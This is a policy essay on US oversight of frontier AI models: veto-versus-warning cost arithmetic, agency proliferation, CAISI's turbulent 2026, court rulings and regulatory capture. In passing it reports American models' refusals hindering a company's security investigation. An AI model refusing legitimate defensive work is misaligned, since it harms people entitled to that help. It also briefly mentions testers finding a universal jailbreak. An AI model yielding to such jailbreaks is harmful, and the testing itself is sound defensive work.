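Halving the false alarms helps more than catching every dangerous model, because most frontier models in the example are safe. A second test helps even more, but it clears some dangerous models that the first test caught, so officials would miss about seven of the 20 instead of four. Two tests of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

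Larger harms make blocking easier to justify. If a wrongful block costs $1 billion and a dangerous release costs $5 billion, blocking every flagged model costs more than it saves. If a dangerous release costs $100 billion, blocking is clearly worthwhile even with this mediocre test. But the worst disasters are probably also the rarest. If only one model in 1,000 would cause a $100 billion disaster, blocking every model this test flags costs more than it saves.

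The harm a block prevents also depends on what other models can do. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, blocking one model prevents very little, which is why Anthropic's comparison with weaker models mattered so much. A wrongful block can harm security as well as sales. According to the senators' letter, the company that OpenAI's models attacked in July had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models' refusals hindered the work.

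The alternative to a veto is a warning, but the example so far compares blocking with doing nothing. Suppose that after a warning, companies hold back 90% of the dangerous models but only 30% of the safe ones, because their engineers can often tell when a tester is wrong. A veto would then stop, on average, only 1.6 more dangerous models than warnings would, and nearly 69 more safe ones. To justify the veto, the harm from releasing a dangerous model would have to be about 43 times the harm from blocking a safe one. If companies are equally likely to ignore true and false warnings, the factor goes back to six. If they are more likely to ignore true ones, perhaps because the most dangerous models are also the most profitable, the case for a veto is stronger than in the first calculation.

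All these numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about a veto, because they have different views of the tests and the companies.

### Between advice and a veto

As a compromise, officials could hold back a flagged model for, say, two weeks while a second team tests it, then either block it or allow its release. If the delay costs a tenth as much as a wrongful block and the second test is as good as the first, the harm would have to be only about one and a half times the cost of a wrongful block to justify intervening, instead of six times. This assumes the second team can do useful work in two weeks, which is probably too short for a full uplift study.

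The Securities and Exchange Commission can similarly suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days without going to court. It once kept a stock suspended for more than a year by issuing one order after another. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled that it could not renew a suspension on the same grounds. An AI law would need a similar limit to prevent repeated two-week delays from becoming a ban.

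A milder rule would let developers release whatever they liked but require a summary of the government's findings to be published the same day. Hospitals and banks could then decide whether to use the model, and insurers could take the findings into account. The rule would also override the administration's reported halt on CAISI's publishing. The summary would have to leave out anything that would help attackers repeat a jailbreak. Publication would do little about dangers to people who never use the model, because customers who are not at risk have less reason to care.

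Congress could also require companies to answer recommendations. By law, the Transportation Secretary has 90 days to tell the NTSB in writing whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and has to give reasons for refusing. OSHA has a similar duty to answer the Chemical Safety Board's recommendations within 180 days. Both deadlines would be too long for a model that goes on sale next week, so an AI company would have to answer before release. A chief executive who had to sign a refusal would probably read the report carefully, and the refusal could become evidence in court if the predicted harm occurred. But a recipient can agree to act and then not follow through, as OSHA did when it never finished its rule on combustible dust.

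These measures could work together. A company would answer each serious finding before release, and officials could impose a short delay only if the company rejected a finding about a severe harm. This would limit delays to cases where advice has failed. The government would have much more power than CAISI has now, but much less than a licensing authority has.

Better records would help settle whether the government needs the power to block a release. CAISI and UK AISI could log every serious finding they give a developer, what they recommended, what the company did and what happened after release. They would have to record small fixes separately from recommendations to delay or withhold a model, or hundreds of fixes would hide a few important refusals. A veto would add little if companies usually accepted even the recommendations to delay or withhold, but a system that relied on advice alone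 would be hard to defend if they kept rejecting warnings that later proved right.

Disasters alone would provide too little evidence. If developers released 50 frontier models a year and one in 50 was dangerous, about one dangerous model would be released each year, and many of those might never cause visible harm. Testers could measure their false alarms much sooner by having other teams retest the models they flagged.

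CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order, and its results might show whether officials followed or went against their experts' advice. Congress could ask for those results now, in a classified session if necessary.

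## Do federal agencies multiply, and what does it cost?

Somebody would have to run those second tests, publish the findings and keep the log of warnings. Congress could give the work to CAISI or to a new body, but critics expect a new body to become one more federal agency that overlaps with others, costs money and never closes. They are right that the government keeps adding bodies, but it also closes a surprising number of them, and much of the cost seems to come from unclear responsibilities rather than from the number of agencies.

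### Counting the agencies

In their Federalist Society essay, Thierer and Chilson listed 15 cabinet agencies, 50 independent commissions and more than 430 "federal departments". The last figure probably comes from the Federal Register, the government's official journal. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Nobody Knows How Many Federal Agencies Exist*, a senator at a 2015 hearing cited the journal for a count of over 430 "departments, agencies, and sub-agencies".

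Including sub-agencies makes a big difference to the count of federal agencies. The Federal Register's website has one entry for the Department of Agriculture and another 36 for units under it. The site also lists the office that administers the federal courts, which is not in the executive branch, and ACTION, a volunteering agency that handed its last duties to another body in the 1990s.

Open the Books, a spending watchdog, went through the whole list in January 2025. Its *DELETE, DELETE, DELETE, DELETE* reports that 75 of the 441 entries were defunct. Of these, 39 were temporary commissions, most of which had studied a single issue and written a report, and 12 had merged into other agencies. The office that runs the website told The Washington Times (2025) that it was "not intended as a list of current agencies".

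The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, publishes a more careful count in its *Sourcebook of United States Executive Agencies*. The first edition listed 115 agencies, defined as federal executive bodies headed by one or more political appointees whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. That definition leaves out many important bureaus, such as the FDA, so the Conference planned to add data on some of them to the second edition.

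Other official lists give other totals. Most of these date from about 2015:

| List | Bodies |
|---|---|
| Unified Agenda, which collects agencies' plans for new rules | 60 |
| Regulations.gov | 89 |
| Administrative Conference's *Sourcebook* | 115 |
| FOIA.gov, for freedom-of-information requests | 252 |
| Federal Register's index | 257 |
| United States Government Manual | 316 |
| USA.gov | 405 |
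| Federal Register's website in 2025, with defunct bodies | 441 |

There is no agreed count of federal agencies because Congress defines "agency" separately for different laws, as Government Executive's *How Big is Government?* (2013) explains. Some bodies are also hard to classify. Congress created the Federal Agricultural Mortgage Corporation, for example, but private shareholders choose two-thirds of its board.

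The number of agencies is a poor guide to the government's size or power. If Congress gave CAISI ten times the staff and the power to block any model, the *Sourcebook*'s total would stay the same, because CAISI would still be a unit of the Commerce Department. The total would rise by one if Congress instead moved CAISI's 40 or so people into a separate office under a Senate-confirmed director, even with no new powers.

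### How often agencies close

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the first serious attempt to find out whether agencies disappear. For *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), he listed 175 bodies that existed within executive departments in 1923 and checked which were still there in 1973. He found that 148 had survived and 27, or 15%, had gone, and concluded that federal bodies were very durable, though not immortal. Over the same period 246 new ones had appeared, which more than doubled the total to 394.

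Kaufman's method could not detect a body that the government created after 1923 and closed before 1973, such as a four-year wartime board, because it would be on neither of his lists. He also left out the independent commissions. His sample leaned towards old, central functions of the state, and *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) notes that he readily admitted this bias.

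Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed agencies from birth instead. He used the Government Manual, which has an appendix of closed agencies, to find 426 that the government had created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had closed. (The article gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.)

Both results can be right. Suppose a government starts with 100 agencies and closes 15 of them over 50 years. In the same period, it creates 100 new ones and closes 60 of those. Comparing the lists at the start and end shows that 85% of the original agencies survived, while tracking the new ones shows that 60% closed. The total has also grown from 100 to 125. Lewis likewise found in the real data that the number of agencies rose steadily despite the closures.

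Lewis counted an agency as dead if it lost all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed, so his 59% figure is not the share of government work that ended. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining duties. CAISI got a new name and a new emphasis in 2025 but stayed within NIST, so by Lewis's rule it was the same agency. If its staff move to the White House under another name and with a somewhat different job, CAISI would count as dead, even if the same people went on testing the same models.

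Agency closures were closely tied to politics. An agency was about 67% more likely to close in a given year if the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when it was created. The risk of closure was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the White House. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive decision.

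Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of closure rises at first, peaks about five years after its creation and then falls. They suggest that politicians need time to learn whether an agency is any good. Agencies were also less likely to close when the deficit was high, even though politicians usually say they close agencies to save money. In the short run, closing an agency costs money for severance pay and for moving its programmes elsewhere.

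CAISI has several of these risk factors. It has no statute, a Democratic administration created it, and it will turn five in late 2028, shortly before the next presidential inauguration. But Lewis left out purely advisory bodies and research institutions, so his figures are a better guide to a licensing authority's prospects than to a testing centre's.

The party that creates an agency can also close it. Boin and colleagues traced the 63 bodies the government set up in Franklin Roosevelt's first term and found that only 16 still existed in 2007. Just over half had lasted no more than 12 years. Of those that closed, 83% did so under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress, often because an emergency had passed or another body had taken over the work.

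### Why Congress creates new ones

New federal agencies are usually created in response to a crisis. Kelly's four detailed cases were the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA and the Space Bureau of the Federal Communications Commission. Some of the agencies he studied also followed years of public campaigning, so a crisis may only determine when an agency is created.

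Congress may also distrust the agency that already has the job. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought it put promotion first, and in 1974 Congress split it and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Some lawmakers have a similar reason for wanting CAISI out of the Commerce Department, which exists to help American business.

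Legislators who win a policy fight want to protect the result from the next president. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) describes how often Congress has designed agencies to limit presidential influence. Limiting that influence is easier with a new agency than with an office deep inside a department.

Finally, creating an agency is a visible way to respond to a crisis. The Bush White House resisted a homeland security department for months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. President Bush then proposed one in a televised address on 6 June 2002, the day an FBI agent told the Senate about warnings the bureau had missed. After a serious AI incident, a president could announce a new agency the same evening. Few voters would notice a tripling of CAISI's budget, though it might be more useful.

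None of these motives gives Congress much reason to close an old agency when it opens a new one. In 2020 Thierer and a colleague, Trace Mitchell, complained about this in RealClearPolicy's *No New Tech Bureaucracy*, a response to a proposal for a new regulator of digital platforms. They asked why the regulator's supporters did not first propose eliminating or curtailing the agencies they considered out of date, which is a fair question to ask of any AI bill.

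### What overlap costs

The law requires the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to report each year on federal bodies that may be doing the same work. The GAO distinguishes three problems: fragmentation, where several agencies work in the same broad area; overlap, where they have similar goals or serve similar people; and duplication, where they provide the same service to the same people.

GAO's *Opportunities to Reduce Duplication, Overlap, and Fragmentation* (2026) puts the financial benefits of acting on its advice since 2011 at about $774.3 billion. By March 2026, Congress and agencies had fully or partly addressed 1,662 of its 2,148 proposals. 610 were still open, including those only partly addressed, and GAO thought finishing them could bring in $100 billion or more.

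GAO's $774 billion total includes savings and extra revenue that have nothing to do with overlap, so it is not the price of having too many agencies. Of the 38 new topics in the 2026 report, only 17 concern duplication, overlap or fragmentation. The largest open item in the report's list of examples, worth an estimated $156.9 billion over ten years, is about Medicare paying more for the same visit at a hospital outpatient department than at a doctor's office. GAO calls its total a rough estimate because it adds up figures from different sources and periods.

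Individual cases provide better evidence. According to Government Executive (2026), 13 agencies work to prevent scams, and GAO wants the FBI to lead a common strategy. Two health agencies share oversight of organ transplants, but GAO found that their joint plan for improving the system lacked specific steps with completion dates. GAO did not propose a merger in either case. It says that a complex problem may need several agencies, but that overlap causes trouble when nobody manages it.

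Nobody has a full list of what the federal government does, which makes overlap hard to find. Doer and Brady, of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, report that the latest official inventory covers more than 2,600 programmes and $7 trillion in spending but is still incomplete. They say programmes accumulate because Congress responds to new priorities without always revisiting the old ones.

### Homeland Security

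DHS was the largest attempt in half a century to solve this problem by merging agencies. It opened in 2003 with roughly 180,000 employees and combined 22 existing agencies, including the Coast Guard, the Secret Service, the customs and immigration services and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the House version of the plan would cost about $3 billion over five years, on top of what the 22 agencies already spent.

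The merger that created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) put most border security under one secretary, which was a real gain. But the main complaint after the September 11 attacks was that the CIA and the FBI had not shared what they knew, and both stayed outside the new department. Congress did not reorganise its own committees to match, and in 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that DHS leaders had to answer to 88 committees and subcommittees.

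The Department of Homeland Security needed years to work as one organisation, and did not get a clean audit of all its accounts until 2013. FEMA had been an independent agency before the merger, and many people blamed its loss of standing and staff for part of the poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Congress restored some of its autonomy in 2006. Katrina would have tested any agency, and FEMA might have failed even without the merger, but a merger can weaken a specialised body for a while.

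### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the 2008 financial crisis, it moved duties rather than whole agencies into the new bureau. Seven federal bodies had shared the job of protecting borrowers, and most of them put it second to keeping banks sound. The Federal Reserve had been able to restrict unfair mortgage lending since 1994 but did not issue broad rules until July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed.

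The CFPB opened in July 2011 with most of these duties. The same law abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had overseen several of the lenders that failed. The consolidation was incomplete because the FTC kept its power over many nonbank lenders and the other bank regulators still examined smaller banks. By early 2025 the CFPB had about 1,700 staff and, by its own count, had won consumers more than $21 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and other relief. It could draw up to about $785 million from the Federal Reserve in fiscal 2024. The relief compares favourably with this funding, but the total doesn't account for lenders' compliance costs or any loans they decided not to make.

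Then the politics changed, and in April 2025 the bureau's new leaders tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 employees. A federal judge blocked them. That July, Congress cut the limit on the bureau's funding by almost half. The bureau would still count as a survivor in a study like Lewis's, even though it could do much less.

Small agencies had a similar experience that year. Officials from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency placed on leave almost all the staff of AmeriCorps, which runs community service programmes, and ordered an end to almost half its grants, according to Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE’s Final Failure*. An AI agency could likewise continue to exist formally after losing the people who know how to test a model. In one respect, that would be worse than closing the agency openly, because companies and the public might assume somebody was still testing models.

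### The Civil Aeronautics Board

Congress can abolish even a powerful licensing authority, as it did with the Civil Aeronautics Board. From 1938 the board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. It protected the established airlines so well that it let no new company become a major national carrier. The board did not control flights within California, and in the mid-1970s a flight between Los Angeles and San Francisco cost less than half as much as one of similar length between Boston and Washington.

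Economists had criticised the Civil Aeronautics Board for years before Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978. By then, the board's own chairman, Alfred Kahn, wanted to deregulate the airlines. The act removed the board's powers in stages, first over routes and then over fares, and closed it on 1 January 1985. The Transportation Department took over its remaining duties, including subsidies for flights to small towns. Congress had meant those subsidies to last ten years, but the government still pays them.

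This case supports Thierer and Chilson's fear of capture, since travellers overpaid for decades to protect existing airlines. It also suggests that any AI licensing law should let the regulator judge only whether a model is too dangerous, not how many companies the market should have. The board decided whether the market needed another airline, while the Federal Aviation Administration decided whether aircraft were safe to fly. Congress abolished the board and kept the Federal Aviation Administration. An AI authority limited in this way could still favour large companies, but it would have fewer ways to do so.

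### Who already deals with frontier AI

By late 2026, at least eight federal bodies had some part in overseeing frontier models. Only CAISI and the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, had that as their sole job.

| Body | Its part in 2026 | Its power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in Commerce | Tests models and writes guidance | None |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, in Commerce | Runs export controls, which took two Anthropic models offline in June | Can require a licence for foreign access, though its authority over AI services is in doubt |
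| NSA, in Defense | Decides which models count as covered under Executive Order 14409 | None under the order |
| Homeland Security, mainly through CISA | Helps defend infrastructure from attacks that use AI | None |
| Treasury | Alerted banks to Mythos and helped develop the plan for an industry-funded body | None |
| Energy | Takes part in CAISI's testing group and has the nuclear weapons scientists | None |
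| FTC | Pursues deceptive claims about AI | Can act against deception, but does not review models in advance |
| Super Intelligence Force, in the White House | Oversees the companies' promises under the Accord | None in law |

Several White House advisers also have a say, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.6.

CAISI tests how well models can hack, and the executive order called for a separate set of classified hacking tests, so there is some duplication. But a second, independent test can prevent a lot of false alarms, so the duplication may be worthwhile as long as the testers compare results and do not each demand several weeks with the same model.

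Fragmentation looks like the bigger problem. In June 2026, one body had the power to restrict Fable, another knew how to test it, and a third had the authority to define a dangerous model. Two of them were in the same department, yet CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the export controls.

Overlapping agencies also create more work for companies. A developer might have to explain the same model to CAISI, the NSA and the White House, and then get an order from a fourth office that none of those three controls. Each extra body that holds a copy of a model's weights also gives spies another place to steal them from.

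### Consolidating or adding

The effect of a new body would depend on what it replaced. With *n* bodies, the number of pairs that might have to coordinate is

n(n − 1) / 2

The eight bodies in the table form 28 pairs. If Congress added a ninth and left the others alone, the number would rise to 36. If the new body absorbed CAISI and the export-control bureau's role in AI models, seven bodies would remain, forming 21 pairs. This is a crude measure, because the Treasury and the Energy Department may rarely need to discuss a model, but it shows how much it matters whether a new body takes over existing roles.

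Some duties could move to a new agency fairly easily. CAISI is small, and Congress could transfer it whole. The export-control bureau could keep its authority over chips and give up decisions about who may use a finished model. The new agency could also take over the NSA's job of deciding which models need special attention.

The expertise behind those decisions would be much harder to move. The NSA will not give a civilian regulator its knowledge of foreign hackers, and the Energy Department's weapons scientists have other work to do. So a new AI agency could end up like DHS, with a large mandate but without the agencies that hold the most important information. It would need staff with security clearances and a legal right to ask the NSA and the Energy Department for help.

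Most of the 2026 bills would give new duties to existing agencies such as the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the NSA. Each plan might work by itself, but if Congress passed several without assigning a lead, companies would face more authorities than they do now, even without a new department.

Thierer and Chilson's count of agencies is therefore a reasonable argument against a new body that only adds to the total, but not against one that takes over duties now scattered across agencies. The count can even support creating that kind of body.

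### What it costs to leave the job to nobody

Leaving a task unassigned can cost more than an agency to do it would have. Before 2008, seven federal bodies had some responsibility for protecting borrowers, but none had it as its main job, and the one with the broadest power over mortgages used that power too late. Better mortgage rules might have stopped some of the worst loans, though they would not have prevented the whole financial crisis.

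AI oversight has similar gaps. CISA waited a long time for access to Mythos, and nobody listed in the table has a standing duty to examine models that a company uses only internally. In June, no official clearly had the job of comparing Fable with weaker models before the government restricted it.

A testing body's budget is small compared with the damage it might prevent. IFP's fully equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year, so it would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by about 1 in 1,200. That is a small reduction, though nobody knows whether CAISI would achieve it.

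A licensing authority with the same budget might cost society far more. If it wrongly held up one model and the delay cost $1 billion, the loss would equal almost 12 years of the authority's spending. The number of agencies and the size of their payrolls therefore matter much less than the powers Congress gives them and how well they use those powers.

### Keeping a new body in check

Congress could put an end date in the law. The House bill on CAISI would expire after five years, which is also the age at which agencies are most likely to close. A sunset clause requires supporters to make their case again, with evidence of what the body has done. This would suit AI because nobody can say what frontier models will be like in five years.

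Agencies do not always close on their end dates, though. Among the New Deal bodies, Boin and colleagues found that the 11 with a sunset clause lasted 21.6 years on average, compared with 29.8 years for the rest. The clauses may have shortened their lives somewhat, but 11 is a small sample, and Congress probably gave the clauses to bodies it already expected to be temporary.

A sunset clause can also close a programme that nearly everyone wants to keep. CISA used to inspect about 3,200 chemical plants to check their security against terrorism. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but one senator objected to a quick vote and it lapsed. GAO warns of a similar problem with FirstNet, the communications network for emergency services, whose legal authority ends in 2027. If Congress does nothing, it is unclear what will happen to $15 billion in payments that FirstNet is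 due to collect and reinvest.

To get rid of a regulator it disliked, an AI company would only have to help block the regulator's renewal. One safeguard would be to put an expiration date on the regulator's power to restrict models but not on its testing. The public would still get warnings from the tests even if Congress could not agree to renew that power.

Housing the work in an existing agency avoids the cost of new payroll, legal and personnel offices. CAISI benefits from this at NIST. But a parent agency can neglect a unit that is not central to its mission, as the Federal Reserve did with consumer protection. NIST has so far given CAISI a very small part of its research money. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the unit its own budget line, with money the department could not spend on anything else.

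If Congress creates a new agency, the law could list the duties each existing agency must give up and set a deadline for doing so. Without such a list, agencies tend to keep their staff and authority and describe the overlap as cooperation. Congress could also have GAO check a bill for overlap before the vote, an idea in the proposed Duplication Scoring Act. The check would cost little, but legislators could ignore the findings.

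An even simpler option, suggested by GAO's advice on scams, is to put one agency in charge. For frontier AI, the president could tell companies to send each model to CAISI, have CAISI arrange any tests by the NSA or the Energy Department, and require the export-control bureau to get CAISI's written assessment before it restricts a model. He could do most of this without Congress, but the next president could undo it just as easily.

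Scheduled reviews would show whether any of these arrangements worked. Texas has reviewed its state agencies regularly since 1977, usually every 12 years, and an agency closes unless the legislature votes to keep it. The state has abolished more than 90 agencies this way, but it moved the functions of over half of them to other bodies. A 12-year cycle would be far too slow for AI, but GAO could report every two years on which models CAISI and the other bodies had tested, how often they had asked a company for the same thing twice, and which risks nobody had examined.

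## Who would control the body: the president, the courts or the companies?

A regular GAO review of CAISI's work would be of little use if someone had already held back or softened the findings. The president can cause that by dismissing the people in charge, and a company can discourage a harsh report by withholding its next model. Courts become involved later, when a company sues, but officials have to anticipate a lawsuit from the start.

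### What the Supreme Court decided in June

Congress used to protect the heads of many independent agencies by letting the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the FTC in Humphrey's Executor in 1935.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and didn't accuse them of any of those failings. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, and that officials who use that power act for the president, so he must be able to dismiss them at will. The Court overruled whatever was left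 of the 1935 decision.

According to Roberts, the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against businesses in-house, and sues them in federal court. An authority that licensed frontier models would probably do all three. Congress could still give its commissioners seven-year terms, but the president could dismiss any of them for refusing to approve a friend's model or to block an opponent's. Gadinis therefore argues that the plans from Sanders, Thune and the Treasury would all give authority to an official whom the president can fire.

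Such a commission would probably keep its powers even after losing its protection from dismissal, because the Court has usually struck down only the dismissal clause and left the rest of the law in place. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power if it had known presidents would come to control them. Congress can't easily take power back, because the president can veto the attempt. This is another reason to put an expiry date on the power to block releases, since the president would then need Congress to renew it.

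The ruling left several questions open. On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook*, about a governor of the Federal Reserve. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reads that case as upholding the governors' protection from dismissal, while Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) says the Court ruled more narrowly that the governor had not had a chance to argue her case. The exception for the Federal Reserve rests on its resemblance to the national banks founded in 1791 and 1816, so an AI agency could hardly claim it.

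The Court also did not decide how far the president controls lower-ranking officials and civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that parts of the opinion were "exceptionally broad".

The passage most useful for an advisory body is about offices that have no executive power. Roberts cited a 1976 case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress legislate. A body that only tested models and reported its findings might fit that description. The Court did not say that Congress could protect the head of such a body from dismissal by the president, but it left room for the argument. Congress almost certainly could not protect the head of a licensing authority.

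### CAISI's year

The ruling changed little for CAISI, which has always been part of the Commerce Department. Its experience in 2026 suggests what could happen to an AI body without legal protection.

In April the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director, but he lasted only four days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic. Mitchell's (2026) *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* gives a milder official version, that the department picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him.

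At about the same time, according to a report in The Information cited by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In May the department deleted the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. It gave no explanation, Transformer notes.

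In June, officials including Cairncross ordered a pause in public reports on model reviews while the government put Trump's executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The order came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to withhold the details of a jailbreak, but not a whole assessment.

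Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected within weeks. In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, he argued that published findings help American researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models (reproduced in Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The halt was not total. NIST lists work on three Chinese models since the order, along with new guidance. CAISI's July assessment of one of them, GLM-5.2, found that the model might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. NIST lists no new public assessment of an American model, but CAISI had rarely published those since 2025, so the order may have affected what its staff felt free to say more than what they published.

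Fall resigned on 20 July, as Axios reported, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took on the job as well. A plan was reported in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) then cited two former officials who said the White House arrangement was informal. An informal reporting line is harder to oversee because there may be no written order for Congress to request.

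Much of this account comes from anonymous sources, and none of them describes anyone altering a finding. The critics' fear is that someone could.

### Why closeness can help

Some people think CAISI would gain from being closer to the president, because it might get more attention and perhaps more money. They have a point, because in June the people the president listened to had far more influence than the people who had tested Anthropic's models. A CAISI director who could attend the right meeting might have changed that.

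UK AISI offers some evidence that a body inside government can publish unwelcome results without special legal independence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer thinks the institute has more influence across government than CAISI does. According to Gadinis, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak and said so publicly.

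A testing body can work closely with the head of government and still speak publicly. The arrangement is much more dangerous when the body reports only in private. If CAISI warned the president about a model and he ignored the warning, nobody outside would know he had received it.

### What judges would make of "unsafe"

Suppose Congress lets an authority block any "unsafe" model without defining "unsafe". The authority decides that a model is unsafe if a skilled attacker can get past its safeguards in an hour. A developer replies that the word covers only models that give attackers help they can't find elsewhere.

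Before 2024, a judge who found the law ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if the judge preferred another. Lawyers called this Chevron deference, after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which herring fishing companies objected to paying for the observers the government required on their boats. Judges now have to decide for themselves what a law means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

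A court could therefore choose the developer's definition of "unsafe" after the authority had built all its tests around a different one. Judges have read safety laws strictly before. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down an OSHA rule that cut the permitted level of benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. According to the leading opinion, "safe" does not mean free of risk, and OSHA first had to show a significant risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of death would clearly not be significant, while one in a thousand might well be. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a frontier model, so an AI authority would struggle to satisfy a court that demanded one.

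*Loper Bright* still leaves agencies some discretion. Judges generally defer to an agency's findings of fact, such as whether a model took over a test network. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". Congress can also expressly authorize an agency to define a term. But since *Slaughter*, any power to define "unsafe" would in practice belong to the president too. Congress could limit that power by listing the harms that count and requiring the authority to publish its test thresholds before applying them.

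The courts offer some protection against a president with a grudge. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason was contrived. A developer could use that precedent if the government's own experts had recorded in writing that they found no serious danger in its model.

Courts do much less about favouritism. Officials who decide not to act against a company rarely have to justify themselves to a judge, and outsiders struggle to challenge an approval. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a case against the FDA's relaxed rules for the abortion pill mifepristone because the doctors who sued could not show that the rules had injured them. Hardly anyone could sue if an agency wrongly allowed the release of an AI model, although the developer can usually sue if its model is wrongly blocked.

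### How companies gain influence

The economist George Stigler offered an explanation of regulatory capture in 1971. A favourable rule may be worth billions to a few companies while costing each member of the public very little, so the companies try harder to get it than the public tries to stop it. Capture can happen without bribery if a regulator comes to rely on the industry for information, recruits and its idea of what is reasonable.

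Protecting commissioners from the president does not prevent companies from influencing them. William Humphrey, the commissioner at the centre of the 1935 case, had close ties to lumber companies that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. Gorsuch retold Humphrey's story to show that independent commissioners were often not the neutral experts their supporters had promised.

There is little direct evidence about AI. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems officials consider, 13 mentioned advocacy, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, whereas Thierer and Chilson feared burdensome rules that shut out smaller rivals. The interviews record experts'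 concerns and don't show whether a company has changed an official's decision.

Studies of other agencies come closer to measuring whether the prospect of a private job influences officials. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. In a study of 336 SEC lawyers, Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that those who hoped for private jobs generally seemed to enforce the law harder, perhaps to show their skill. However, lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

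The difference may come from what future employers reward. A CAISI researcher who breaks a famous model's safeguards will impress AI companies, so ambition could make testers tougher. An official who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable has less to gain from being strict. A long ban on joining the industry would remove the temptation to be lenient, but it would deter many of the people CAISI needs.

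A milder rule could make staff sell their shares in AI companies and bar them from testing a former employer's models. Burns could have led the centre under such a rule and left the testing of Anthropic's models to others. The administration doesn't seem to have applied a general principle about industry ties, since CAISI's head of AI safety used to work at OpenAI.

Companies also have leverage over testers who depend on them for access to the next model. UK AISI's publication of the GPT-5.5 jailbreak suggests that a tester in this position can still be frank, but one case is not enough to show how many findings testers have softened. Compulsory access, as in Warner's July bill, would address this problem directly.

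Pressure from the president and from companies can also combine. If the president can dismiss a company's examiner, a company with influence with the president has a way to get that examiner removed.

### Which safeguards are left

| Safeguard | Does it survive *Slaughter*? | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of the head from dismissal | Not if the body uses executive power, and unclear if it only investigates and reports | The body could still depend on companies |
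| A legal duty to publish | Very probably | Officials could delay reports, classify them or strip them of content |
| Fixed funding | Yes | The head could decline to spend the money |
| Inspector-general review | Yes | The president could dismiss the inspector general |
| Reports to Congress | Yes | Congress might not read them or might keep them secret |
| A body outside government | Yes, if it has no government powers | Companies could control its money or its access |

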